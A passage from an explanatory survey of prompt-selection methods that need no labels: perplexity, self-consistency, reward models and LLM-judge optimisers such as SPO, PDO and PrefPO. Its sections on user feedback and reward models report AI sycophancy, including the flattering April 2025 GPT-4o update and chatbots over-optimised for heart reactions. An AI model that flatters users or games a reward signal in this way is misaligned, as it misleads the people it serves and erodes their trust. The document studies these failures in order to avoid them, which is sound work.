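$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\Big)$$

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed that prompts work better when their wording is familiar to the model. They computed the perplexity of each prompt with an input filled in and averaged it over 1,000 inputs. This score depends only on the text that goes into the model, so the model doesn't have to answer anything.

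If prompts with lower perplexity are more accurate, perplexity and accuracy should have a negative rank correlation. With OPT 175B, the correlation ranged from −0.81 on a news classification task to +0.23 on detecting offensive tweets. The three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat hand-written prompts by an average of 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with Bloom. The differences varied widely between tasks, and on the news task with Bloom, the low-perplexity prompts did 12.5 points worse than the hand-written ones.

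Low perplexity also seems to have little to do with which prompts suit a particular model. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

Some of the correlation between low perplexity and better results came from formatting. On word translation, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results, and the correlation was weaker among those prompts alone. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes a way to check for such effects by comparing a correct text with an incorrect one that differs in a few decisive words, and calculating how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words.

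### The methods compared on the same tasks

These experiments used different tasks, prompts and models. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods together on 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each. It used ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters and reported mainly on OPT 2.7B because the others behaved similarly.

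No method was best on every dataset. The best existing one, global entropy, chose prompts whose F1 averaged 87.8% of the best available prompt's. It did well on datasets with roughly balanced classes and poorly on the others. Mutual information did best on the imbalanced datasets, though Yang and colleagues had excluded very imbalanced ones. Local entropy and perplexity chose prompts that did no better than the average prompt.

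The result for local entropy contradicts its 9.6% gain in the experiments on example order, probably because the candidates failed in different ways. Many bad orders led the model to repeat one label, so it made sense to avoid excessive confidence. Yang and colleagues compared differently worded instructions without worked examples, where low entropy was the better sign. They suggest that their perplexity result differed from that of Gonen and colleagues because their prompt formats were more varied, whereas Gonen and colleagues had always put the input first in their classification prompts.

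Yang and colleagues then combined parts of the methods and reached 95.0% of the best prompt's F1, but this version picks a different prompt for each input. An optimiser that has to return one prompt can't use it directly. A second improvement does return a single prompt. It corrects the model's answer probabilities by dividing each one by its average over all the inputs:

$$\tilde q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(y\mid x_i)}$$

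Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.7 on the rest. Without the correction, it always answers "yes". The correction divides each probability by its average across the inputs, which is 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". On the second half, "yes" then scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, and "no" scores 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, so the answer becomes "no". With this correction, the prompts selected by mutual information reached 96.9% of the best prompt's F1. Because the correction changes the model's answers, the finished system has to apply it too.

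### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer word is not very informative, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. A more informative signal is whether different lines of reasoning lead to the same answer when the model is run several times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to answer questions. They sampled 40 outputs per question and took the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

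They also found that the share of outputs agreeing with the most common answer was strongly correlated with accuracy. If $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the answers in $m$ outputs and $\hat a$ is the most common one, this share is the *self-consistency*:

$$\text{SC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_j=\hat a]$$

Weighting the votes by PaLM's length-adjusted probabilities gave almost the same accuracy as counting them equally. PaLM assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was not well calibrated.

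A program can score a prompt by averaging its self-consistency over many questions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024) tested this in *GLaPE* with GPT-3.5 and ten outputs per question. With one common prompt on GSM8K, the outputs agreed 82.1% of the time on average when the most common answer was right and 49.3% when it was wrong. But the rank correlation between a prompt's self-consistency and its accuracy ranged from −0.13 to 0.75 across eight reasoning datasets.

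One of their examples shows that a prompt that leads to a wrong answer can score as high on self-consistency as one that leads to the right answer. They tried five prompts on a question whose correct answer was 31. Two led to 31, with self-consistency of 100% and 70%, and the other three led to 36, with 70%, 40% and 30%.

GLaPE corrects this by comparing prompts that reach the same answer. Since 36 had low agreement under two of its three prompts, the 70% under the third was probably a fluke. If prompt $i$ has answer $a_i$ and self-consistency $c_i$, GLaPE finds the scores $f_i$ that minimise

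$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\,(f_i-f_j)^2$$

The first sum keeps each score close to the prompt's own self-consistency, and the second pulls together the scores of prompts with the same answer. In the example, the wrong prompt with 70% drops to 50.0, while the right prompt with 70% rises to 81.8. (These are the published scores. They match the formula if the second sum counts each pair twice. Counting each pair once gives 52.5 and 80.)

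GLaPE's rank correlation with accuracy was higher than that of self-consistency on all eight datasets, but it ranged from 0.04 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues also replaced accuracy with GLaPE in the optimiser OPRO. On every dataset, the resulting prompts scored within about 2 points of those found with labels. On GSM8K, prompts found with GLaPE reached 77.7%, compared with 76.6% for those found with labels and 75.1% for those found with self-consistency alone.

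These final accuracies are weaker evidence for the signal than they seem. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need background knowledge, GLaPE's correlation with accuracy was only 0.18, yet the prompt it chose beat the starting prompt by 4.1 points. If most of the prompts OPRO proposed were better than the starting prompt, even a random choice among them would have shown a gain.

The method saves labels but needs many more model runs. Zhang and colleagues generated 128 prompts per search and used 100 questions, so ten outputs per question for each prompt make about 128,000 in total. Scoring the same prompts by accuracy, with one output per question, would take 12,800.

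### What the methods need from the model

Some commercial interfaces return only text, which rules out part of these methods, as Yang and colleagues point out. The methods need the following:

| Signal | What the task model's interface must return |
|---|---|
| Mutual information, local entropy | The probability of each possible answer |
| Prompt perplexity | The probability of every token in the prompt |
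| Agreement among prompts | One answer per prompt and input for majority voting, or answer probabilities for the other two votes |
| Global entropy | One answer per input |
| Self-consistency, GLaPE | Several sampled answers per input |

The method based on agreement among prompts also uses probabilities to filter out weak candidates. Liao and colleagues found that this step added only about 0.6 points, so it can be left out. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a program can estimate them by sampling. For example, if the model answers "yes" in seven of ten runs, 0.7 can be used as the probability of "yes" in the formula for mutual information. This takes ten times as many runs, and the estimates are rough.

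All of these methods also need answers that a program can compare. Labels and numbers are easy to compare, but two good summaries rarely have the same wording. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-consistency could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to tell whether two outputs agree.

### Consistent errors

These signals fail when the model is consistently wrong. On StrategyQA, the outputs agreed 95.4% of the time when the answer was right and 90.6% when it was wrong, so agreement barely separated the two. One question asks whether Iggy Pop was named after his father. GPT-3.5 answered no, even though it explained that he was James Newell Osterberg Jr. and his father was James Newell Osterberg Sr. On such questions, almost every prompt led to the wrong answer, with very high agreement. GLaPE could not correct this because it only compares prompts that give the same answer,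 and here almost all of them did.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much these questions mattered by removing every question that no prompt answered correctly with more than 50% agreement. GLaPE's correlation with accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.41 on StrategyQA and from 0.04 to 0.40 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Removing random questions instead didn't help. But finding the questions to remove requires the correct answers, so the test helps explain the low correlations but can't be used to raise them when there are no labels.

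Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem either, because it only measures agreement on a wrong answer more precisely. A prompt search can make the problem worse by finding prompts that raise agreement without improving the answers. For example, "If in doubt, answer no" would make a model more consistent on yes/no questions. Mutual information would penalise a prompt that always leads to "no", but not one that leads the model to answer "yes" when the question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. If the inputs were split evenly between those two cases, the second prompt would score one bit, the maximum for yes/no answers.

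### When the signals still help

Signals that don't require labels are most useful for finding prompts that have plainly failed. If a prompt makes the model predict the same label for every input, global entropy is 0, and the failure is visible without knowing the right answers.

Label-free signals can be better than accuracy for selecting prompts when there are very few labels. Sorensen and colleagues compared mutual information with accuracy computed on the same examples. With only a handful of examples, selecting by mutual information gave better prompts on average on all eight datasets, though accuracy often overtook it as the number of labels grew. Mutual information can therefore be used to narrow a long list of prompts before choosing among the rest with a labelled set.

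Agreement can also guide labelling. Wang and colleagues suggest treating low self-consistency as a sign that the model is unsure, so inputs with low agreement are good candidates for an expert to label. The expert should also label some high-agreement answers, since these can include errors the model makes consistently.

All these results come from older models, the latest being GPT-3.5 and small open models from 2024. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but these signals work only if its wrong answers are less consistent than its right ones. A user can check this on their own task by labelling a modest sample of answers and comparing the average agreement of right and wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, the gap was 33 points on GSM8K and 5 on StrategyQA. A gap as small as StrategyQA's would be a reason to stop selecting prompts by agreement and work on labelling answers instead.

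## Human preferences and models trained to predict quality

Answer keys and agreement between runs don't help much with open-ended outputs such as summaries and letters. People can judge these directly, but their time is expensive. An optimiser can use only a small number of human judgements, or a model trained to predict them.

### Why people compare instead of grading

People may use a rating scale differently, so that one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. Asking which of two outputs is better avoids this problem. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both formats on seven tasks with 100 people each. On one task, some people estimated the distances between pairs of cities, while others only chose the longer of two distances. When Shah and colleagues used the estimates to work out which distance was longer, the answer was wrong 46%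 of the time, compared with 17% for direct choices. Direct choices had lower error on all seven tasks, though sometimes only by a few points. They also took less time, partly because one answer covers two items.

However, a choice doesn't show how much better one output is. Suppose prompt A gives slightly better outputs than prompt B on six of ten inputs and useless ones on the other four. A wins the comparison by six to four, even though B is better on average. Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where people make few enough errors, and suggest first trying both grades and comparisons on a few items with known answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), grades and rankings of the same two responses sometimes favoured different ones.

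The *Bradley-Terry formula* turns choices into scores. It gives each prompt $p$ a score $u(p)$, and the probability that people prefer the output of $p$ to that of $p'$ is

$$P(p\succ p')=\sigma\big(u(p)-u(p')\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(p)-u(p'))}}$$

A program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A's score is about 1.1 higher. If B beats C just as often, A's score should be about 2.2 higher than C's, and A should beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The formula assumes that one scale fits everyone's choices, so it can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also determines only the differences between scores, so it can't show whether the best prompt is good enough to use.

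### Choosing a prompt from a person's preferences

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, built an optimiser that works from such choices alone:

1. A language model writes 200 candidate prompts from example inputs and outputs supplied by the user.
2. A second model turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network learns to predict $u(p)$ from the embedding by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the choices so far.
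3. The optimiser takes the prompt with the highest predicted score and looks for another to compare it with. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score and takes the highest total. The bonus is larger for prompts that differ from the one already picked and from those in earlier comparisons.
4. The user sees an output from each of the two prompts and picks the better one. The network then trains again on all the choices, and the optimiser returns to step 3.

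A set of 200 prompts contains 19,900 pairs, far too many for one person to judge. The network makes the search feasible because each choice the person makes also changes the predictions for similar prompts. At the end, the optimiser returns the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has tried.

Each run used 150 judgements, though some tasks needed far fewer. For giving the second letter of a word, the optimiser found a prompt with 100% accuracy after 4 judgements. For naming the larger of two animals, the best prompt had 55% accuracy after 60 judgements and 100% after 120.

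These numbers are probably optimistic, because no people took part. Lin and colleagues measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 examples and used the Bradley-Terry formula to simulate the choices. They also scaled the scores to keep the choices from being too noisy. With that scaling, a prompt one standard deviation better than another wins more than 99.9% of the time.

A real user sees only one output from each prompt. Suppose one prompt is right on 80% of questions and another on 60%, independently of each other. Then only the better prompt is right on 32% of questions, and only the worse one is right on 12%. When exactly one output is correct, it comes from the worse prompt 27% of the time, and even a perfect judge would pick the worse prompt's output in those cases. When Lin and colleagues made the simulated choices very noisy, their method lost its advantage over the others they tested.

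A language model can also make the choices. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten volunteers agreed with the model's grades 87% of the time on 20 examples.

### Feedback from users in deployment

A deployed system can collect judgements from its users, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper studies mouse and eye movements as a substitute. Every user produces these, but they depend strongly on the length of the response.

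Thumbs-up ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in production, reports three biases:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favours long answers over asking.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.
- The share of positive ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

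The difference between uses cancels out if every candidate prompt receives the same mix of requests. The other biases remain, because a prompt can tell the model to ask fewer questions or flatter the user more.

Users can also like responses that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found more positive ratings than usual for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions. But they stayed above average when it had distorted their beliefs about reality, perhaps because people don't notice they have come to believe something false.

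Companies also run *A/B tests*, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compare the results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably contributed to this behaviour. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Before restoring the old model, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. If a prompt can reduce flattery, an optimiser that selects prompts by user ratings could also find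 one that increases it.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used A/B tests to select prompts for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested up to three new prompts against the incumbent for about 48 hours and measured how many users returned the next day. They first excluded any prompt that did worse on separate tests of safety and sycophancy. The measured gains added up to a 29.4% improvement in next-day return, or 13.2% after a statistical correction for prompts that won partly by chance.

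Zhu and colleagues chose this measure because the system records it automatically, whereas symptom surveys burden users and miss those who drop out. They also cite evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more. But this correlation doesn't show that a prompt which brings more people back will help them recover, since people who are already improving may use the chatbot more.

An A/B test of this kind may give the optimiser only one number per prompt, without showing which conversations went badly. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, designed an optimiser for this case. A language model describes the tested prompts by a few features, such as how tightly they control the answer format, and a statistical model picks promising combinations of features to try next. With 30 evaluations per task, it had the best overall results of five methods on ten benchmark tasks.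 Within each task, every prompt was scored on the same 250 or 500 questions. An A/B test has a different group of users for each prompt, so its scores would be noisier.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from past judgements to score new outputs. It is usually a language model whose last layer returns a number, $R(x,y)$, for output $y$ on input $x$. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, training reduces

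$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

The training loss for the reward model $R$ is small when $R$ scores the preferred output much higher than the other output. This loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to outputs instead of prompts. To score a prompt, the optimiser runs the task model on the selection set and averages $R$ over the outputs.

A reward model can also learn from single reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened for about 0.1% of messages. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 requests. Across the versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests.

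None of those versions had been trained to earn hearts. When Han and colleagues used the reward model in training, hearts rose by 28% with the strongest weighting, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Over-optimised models also repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had correctly predicted that users would send more hearts, but hearts were an incomplete measure of quality. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart for a refusal.

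### Predicting success without running the prompt

A reward model scores outputs, so the optimiser still has to run the task model on every example. Some predictors avoid this by scoring the prompt itself. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) introduced an early one, Prompt-OIRL, in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*. It uses embeddings of a question and a prompt to predict whether the task model will answer correctly. It learned from records of how six well-known prompts performed on arithmetic problems, and it can choose a different prompt for each question. With 110 candidates, choosing one and running GPT-3.5 with it cost about $0.0006 per question, while running all 110 and having GPT-3.5 check its own answers cost about $0.10.

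Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B as a predictor that reads the question and the prompt directly. They ran each of 11,530 prompts ten times on its question and trained the predictor to judge whether more than half of the answers were right. They also trained it to predict four statistics, including how consistent the outputs are and how uncertain the task model is about the question without any prompt. On held-out examples, it was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 69% for a predictor built like Prompt-OIRL's.

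This accuracy may overstate how well the predictor chooses between prompts. Of the four statistics, the predictor gave the most weight to uncertainty about the question, which is the same for every prompt. If every prompt succeeded on the same half of the questions and failed on the rest, a predictor that recognised the easy questions would be 100% accurate but useless for choosing a prompt. A better test would pair a prompt that worked with one that failed on the same question and count how often the predictor prefers the one that worked.

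Chen and colleagues use a language model to rewrite any prompt that is predicted to fail. Across seven datasets, this raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B from 55% to 60%, while the best competing method reached 58%. The gains ranged from 1 point on difficult science questions to 15 on legal definitions. On medical questions, which were not in the predictor's training data, accuracy rose from 47% to 52%.

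### Where learned scorers fail

An optimiser keeps producing new prompts, and learned scorers are often less accurate on material unlike their training data. Sun and colleagues tested their scorer, Prompt-OIRL, on new questions, using both prompts from its training data and new prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the task model, its predictions on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, were 96% accurate for the training prompts and 86% for the new ones. With TigerBot-13B on another arithmetic set, accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, it was about 65% for both kinds of prompt, no better than when GPT-3.5 checked its own answers.

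Scorers can also prefer a certain length or style. In one experiment, Lin, Dai and colleagues used a small reward model to score answers about what to do in Atlantic City. A paragraph scored 82, and a longer numbered list of similar attractions scored 180. The list may deserve some of its higher score because it gave more detail. To find out how much of the difference is due to formatting, a user could score the same content in both forms.

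An optimiser that averages scores would keep a new prompt that lost 10 points on each of nine questions but gained 98 on a tenth. Counting the questions on which each prompt scores higher would prevent this, but would ignore the size of the differences.

Changing the task model can also cause errors, because a predictor like Chen and colleagues' learns which prompts work for one model. Their rewritten prompts also raised average accuracy by about 5 points on each of two other models. This may not mean the predictor works for those models, because clear instructions may help any model, even if the predictor is wrong about which prompts need rewriting. On one set of logic puzzles, LLaMA-3-8B was right 66% of the time without optimisation, and GPT-4o was right 96% of the time. A predictor trained on LLaMA-3-8B would probably predict many failures that GPT-4o doesn't have. A user who changes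 the task model should therefore check the predictions again by running some prompts on the new model.

### Ensembles of reward models

One response to these errors is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

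$$\bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

Suppose one output scores 6 from all five models, and another scores 5 from four models and 15 from the fifth. The second has a higher mean (7 versus 6) but a lower minimum (5 versus 6). With $\lambda=0.5$, the penalty reduces the second output's score to −1, while the first output's score stays at 6.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They generated up to 12,500 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score, which resembles choosing among many candidate prompts. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they reversed 25% of the training preferences. Ensembles of reward models then improved the quality of the chosen answers by up to about 75% over a single reward model. When they averaged the ensemble's scores, quality still began to fall once they chose from enough answers. This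 didn't happen when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models.

However, those preferences were reversed at random, whereas the biases in user feedback are systematic. If people consistently prefer lists, five models trained on their choices will all learn to score lists higher, and neither the minimum nor the penalty will correct the bias. Scorers trained on different kinds of judgement are less likely to share an error. Han and colleagues, for example, combined their model of heart reactions with separate models of helpfulness and safety, both trained on expert judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious use of user ratings. Its developers stopped training directly on models of user behaviour after a failed experiment, and now use them only as additional scores when ranking sampled outputs. They also keep a new version's win rate,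 as measured by their reward models, below 70%, and report that this prevents over-optimisation.

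## Language models as judges of competing prompts

A reward model needs training on past judgements before it is useful. An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades outputs by following written instructions, so an optimiser can use one on a new task straight away. Results from experiments with LLM judges vary widely, largely because the judges can recognise correct answers on only some tasks.

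### Grading one output or comparing two

In *pointwise* judging, the judge reads an input, one output and a rubric that describes each grade, and returns a number, often from 1 to 5. The optimiser averages these grades over the selection set. In *pairwise* judging, the judge reads two prompts' outputs on the same input and picks the better one. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, by Wu, Verma and colleagues, introduces the Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), which uses pairwise judging. For questions with free-text answers, PDO's judge compares accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, writes about 100 words of reasoning and names a winner.

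Grading answers from 1 to 5 can miss small differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A's answers are slightly better than prompt B's on all 50 questions, and every answer deserves a 4. Both prompts average 4, but a careful judge that compares each pair of answers directly would pick A's all 50 times.

Wu and colleagues tested the two formats on MS MARCO, a set of real search questions. They selected one prompt by average grade and one by pairwise comparisons from the same 50 candidates. A grader with access to reference answers then scored both. Pairwise judging selected the better prompt in 7 of the 8 combinations of judge model and question type.

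Pairwise judging takes more planning, because 50 prompts form 1,225 pairs, and the optimiser can't afford to test them all on many inputs.

### SPO: keeping the winner

The simplest pairwise optimiser keeps one prompt and replaces it whenever the judge prefers a new one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, SPO, in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*. SPO starts with a basic prompt and three questions from the dataset, and then repeats the following round ten times:

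1. A language model reads the incumbent and its three outputs and writes a revised prompt.
2. The task model answers the same three questions with the revised prompt.
3. The judge compares the two sets of outputs four times, in random order.
4. If the revised prompt wins, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise SPO discards it.

A round of SPO takes eight model calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer and four to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini both answered and judged. SPO's prompts averaged 66.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for a standard instruction to reason step by step. OPRO, which scores prompts against known answers, reached 66.6. An SPO search cost $0.15 on average, and an OPRO search cost $4.51.

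Using more questions didn't always help. On a task about following directions, results rose with the first few questions and then levelled off or fell. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the judge becomes less accurate when it has to read more text at once.

SPO keeps no record of the prompts it has discarded, so a single wrong verdict can lose a good prompt. Xiang and colleagues argue that biases in the judge don't affect the overall trend, because each verdict only sets the starting point for the next revision. This is plausible for random errors, but a judge that always prefers confident answers, for example, will choose the prompt that produces more confident answers as the starting point each time.

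Wu and colleagues ran SPO with Llama 3.3 70B on 16 of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). On at least eight of them, the model did worse with SPO's prompt than with no added instructions. Most of these losses were small, but on a task about tracking three objects as people swap them, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.6%.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

PDO keeps a pool of prompts and remembers every comparison. It records them in a *win matrix*, where $W_{ij}$ is the number of times that the judge has preferred the output of prompt $i$ to that of prompt $j$. It ranks prompts by their *Copeland score*, the number of opponents that a prompt beats in more than half of their comparisons:

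$$C(i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\Big[\frac{W_{ij}}{W_{ij}+W_{ji}}>\frac12\Big]$$

Suppose each pair of three prompts has met ten times, with the following results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Copeland score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| B | 4 | – | 10 | 1 | 70% |
| C | 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 20% |

A has the highest Copeland score because it beats both opponents, although B wins more comparisons overall. If the optimiser added more weak prompts like C to the pool, B's average win rate would rise further, but A would still rank first as long as it kept beating every other prompt. However, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one, and A's lead over B is based on only ten comparisons.

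PDO therefore spends its comparisons on pairs whose order is still in doubt. It uses a method called *Double Thompson Sampling*, which represents the uncertainty about each pair by a probability distribution, $\text{Beta}(W_{ij}+1,\,W_{ji}+1)$, over the true win rate. Each round works as follows:

1. For each prompt, PDO counts the opponents that it might plausibly beat more than half the time, given the results so far. It keeps the prompts with the highest count.
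2. It draws a random win rate from the distribution for each pair and picks the prompt that beats the most opponents in this draw.
3. It sets aside the opponents that this prompt has clearly beaten. It then draws new win rates for the others and picks the one that does best against the chosen prompt.
4. The judge compares the two prompts on a batch of inputs, and PDO adds the results to the win matrix.

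In the example, A's six wins and four losses against B give a distribution with 73% of its probability above one half. A random draw from it will often put B ahead, so testing A against B again is worthwhile. B's ten wins over C leave almost no doubt that B is better, so PDO rarely needs to repeat that comparison.

After rounds 10 and 20, PDO drops the ten lowest-ranked prompts and adds ten variations on the top three. Wu and colleagues compared searches with and without this step and found that it significantly raised accuracy on 8 of the 16 BBH tasks and significantly lowered it on none.

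In the PDO experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the answers. On 13 of the 16 tasks, PDO's prompt did better than SPO's, two standard reasoning instructions and no added instructions. On Web of Lies, which asks whether a person at the end of a chain of statements is telling the truth, it scored 94.2%, compared with 86.1% for the next best. On two of the other three tasks, PDO's prompt did worse than no added instructions.

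### How the judge's accuracy limits the search

The third task where PDO did not come first was Geometric, in which a model must identify the shape that a set of drawing commands produces. PDO's prompt reached 59.8% there. When Wu and colleagues used known answers to select from the same pool of prompts, they reached 71.2%, so the pool contained better prompts that the judge had failed to pick.

They then measured how often the judge chose the correct answer when two prompts gave different answers. Llama 3.3 was right only 59% of the time on Geometric, but 89% on Tracking-7, a task that involves tracking seven objects as people swap them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% and 98% of the time on the same two tasks. With Claude as the judge, PDO overtook SPO on Geometric.

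A simple calculation shows how much these differences matter. Take the questions on which exactly one of two prompts is right, and let $w$ be the share on which that prompt is A. If the judge picks the correct answer with probability $a$, then A wins a share of

$$aw+(1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose there are 20 such questions and A is right on 13 of them, so $w$ is 0.65. A perfect judge gives A 65% of the wins. A judge that is 87% accurate gives it about 61% on average, and one that is 59% accurate gives it about 53%. If the judge's errors are independent, the 87% judge puts A ahead on these 20 questions about 88% of the time. The 59% judge puts A ahead only about half the time and B ahead about a third of the time, and the rest are ties.

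A judge's preference for one style can change which prompt wins when both prompts are often right or wrong on the same questions. Suppose prompts A and B are compared on 100 questions. On 20 of them only one prompt is right, A on 13 and B on 7, and the judge picks the correct answer every time. On the other 80, both are right or both are wrong. If the judge picks B's answer for its style on 48 of those and A's on 32, B wins by 55 to 45, even though A answers more questions correctly.

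PDO faces this problem on BBH because its judge compares the reasoning when two answers are the same. Wu and colleagues found these verdicts noisier than verdicts on different answers, so they tested giving them less weight. In one version, the winner of such a comparison gets 0.7 of a win and the loser 0.3. With this weighting, B's lead in the example shrinks to 50.2–49.8. The change often made the search steadier on tasks where verdicts on reasoning were noisy. For tasks with short answers, an optimiser could also count matching answers as ties, though it would then lose any information in the reasoning.

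### Checking the result with other judges and people

When the same model guides the search and scores the result, a prompt may do well only because it suits that model. Wu and colleagues checked for this on MS MARCO questions that ask for a description. They took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO and had five models grade the same saved outputs from 1 to 5:

| Grader | PDO | SPO | Difference |
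|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (used in the search) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

All five models put PDO ahead, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from a bias specific to Llama. Re-scoring can't rule out a bias that all five share, such as one toward fuller answers.

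The small human check mentioned earlier, in which ten volunteers agreed with Llama's grades 87% of the time, partly tested this. It used 20 questions on which Llama had graded the PDO and SPO outputs differently, and the volunteers didn't know which optimiser had produced which output. However, Llama was given the reference answers for this grading, while the judge in the search had none. The check therefore supports the final scores more than the verdicts that selected the prompts.

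### PrefPO with and without known answers

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tested a judge both with and without known answers in *PrefPO*. Their optimiser starts with two prompts and repeats the following steps 15 times:

1. It draws two prompts at random from the pool, and the task model runs both on the training questions.
2. The judge reads the outputs and a short description of the goal. It picks the better set of outputs and comments on them. It doesn't see the prompts, so it has to judge them by what they produce.
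3. Another model call rewrites the losing prompt in response to the comments, and the new prompt joins the pool.

A wrong verdict does less harm in PrefPO than in SPO, because PrefPO never removes a prompt from its pool, though it may revise the better of the two prompts. The choice of the final prompt matters more, and on BBH Singhal and colleagues made it by accuracy on labelled validation questions. They apparently did this even in the runs described as label-free, where only the training questions came without answers.

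With GPT-4o as the task model and GPT-5 as the judge and reviser, PrefPO averaged 87.5% on nine BBH tasks when the judge saw the known answers, about the same as MIPROv2 (87.3%) and GEPA (87.0%). Without them, it averaged 83.9%. On six tasks the answers made little difference, but on the other three they mattered a great deal:

| Task | Judge without known answers | Judge with known answers |
|---|---|---|
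| Movie recommendations | 77.4% | 85.9% |
| Geometric shapes | 80.7% | 91.5% |
| Disambiguation | 67.7% | 81.8% |

In the disambiguation task, a model decides whom a pronoun refers to or whether the sentence leaves it unclear. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the more accurate of two prompts for this task. Without known answers, the judge was right 42% to 54% of the time, no better than guessing, and reading more examples didn't help. With 50 labelled examples, it was right 90% of the time. Revisions made without answers lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on average. The final prompt still beat the 54.8% that GPT-4o scored without optimisation, perhaps because the labelled validation questions filtered out the bad revisions.

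The judge did much better on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 IFEval prompts that GPT-4o fails at least some of the time. It picked the better prompt 82% of the time, again without known answers but with explicit requirements, such as a minimum word count. For 82.4% of the set, PrefPO found prompts whose outputs met every requirement in all 20 test runs. Some of these prompts succeeded by adding restrictions the task didn't call for, a problem discussed in a later section.

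### When revision without experts makes a prompt worse

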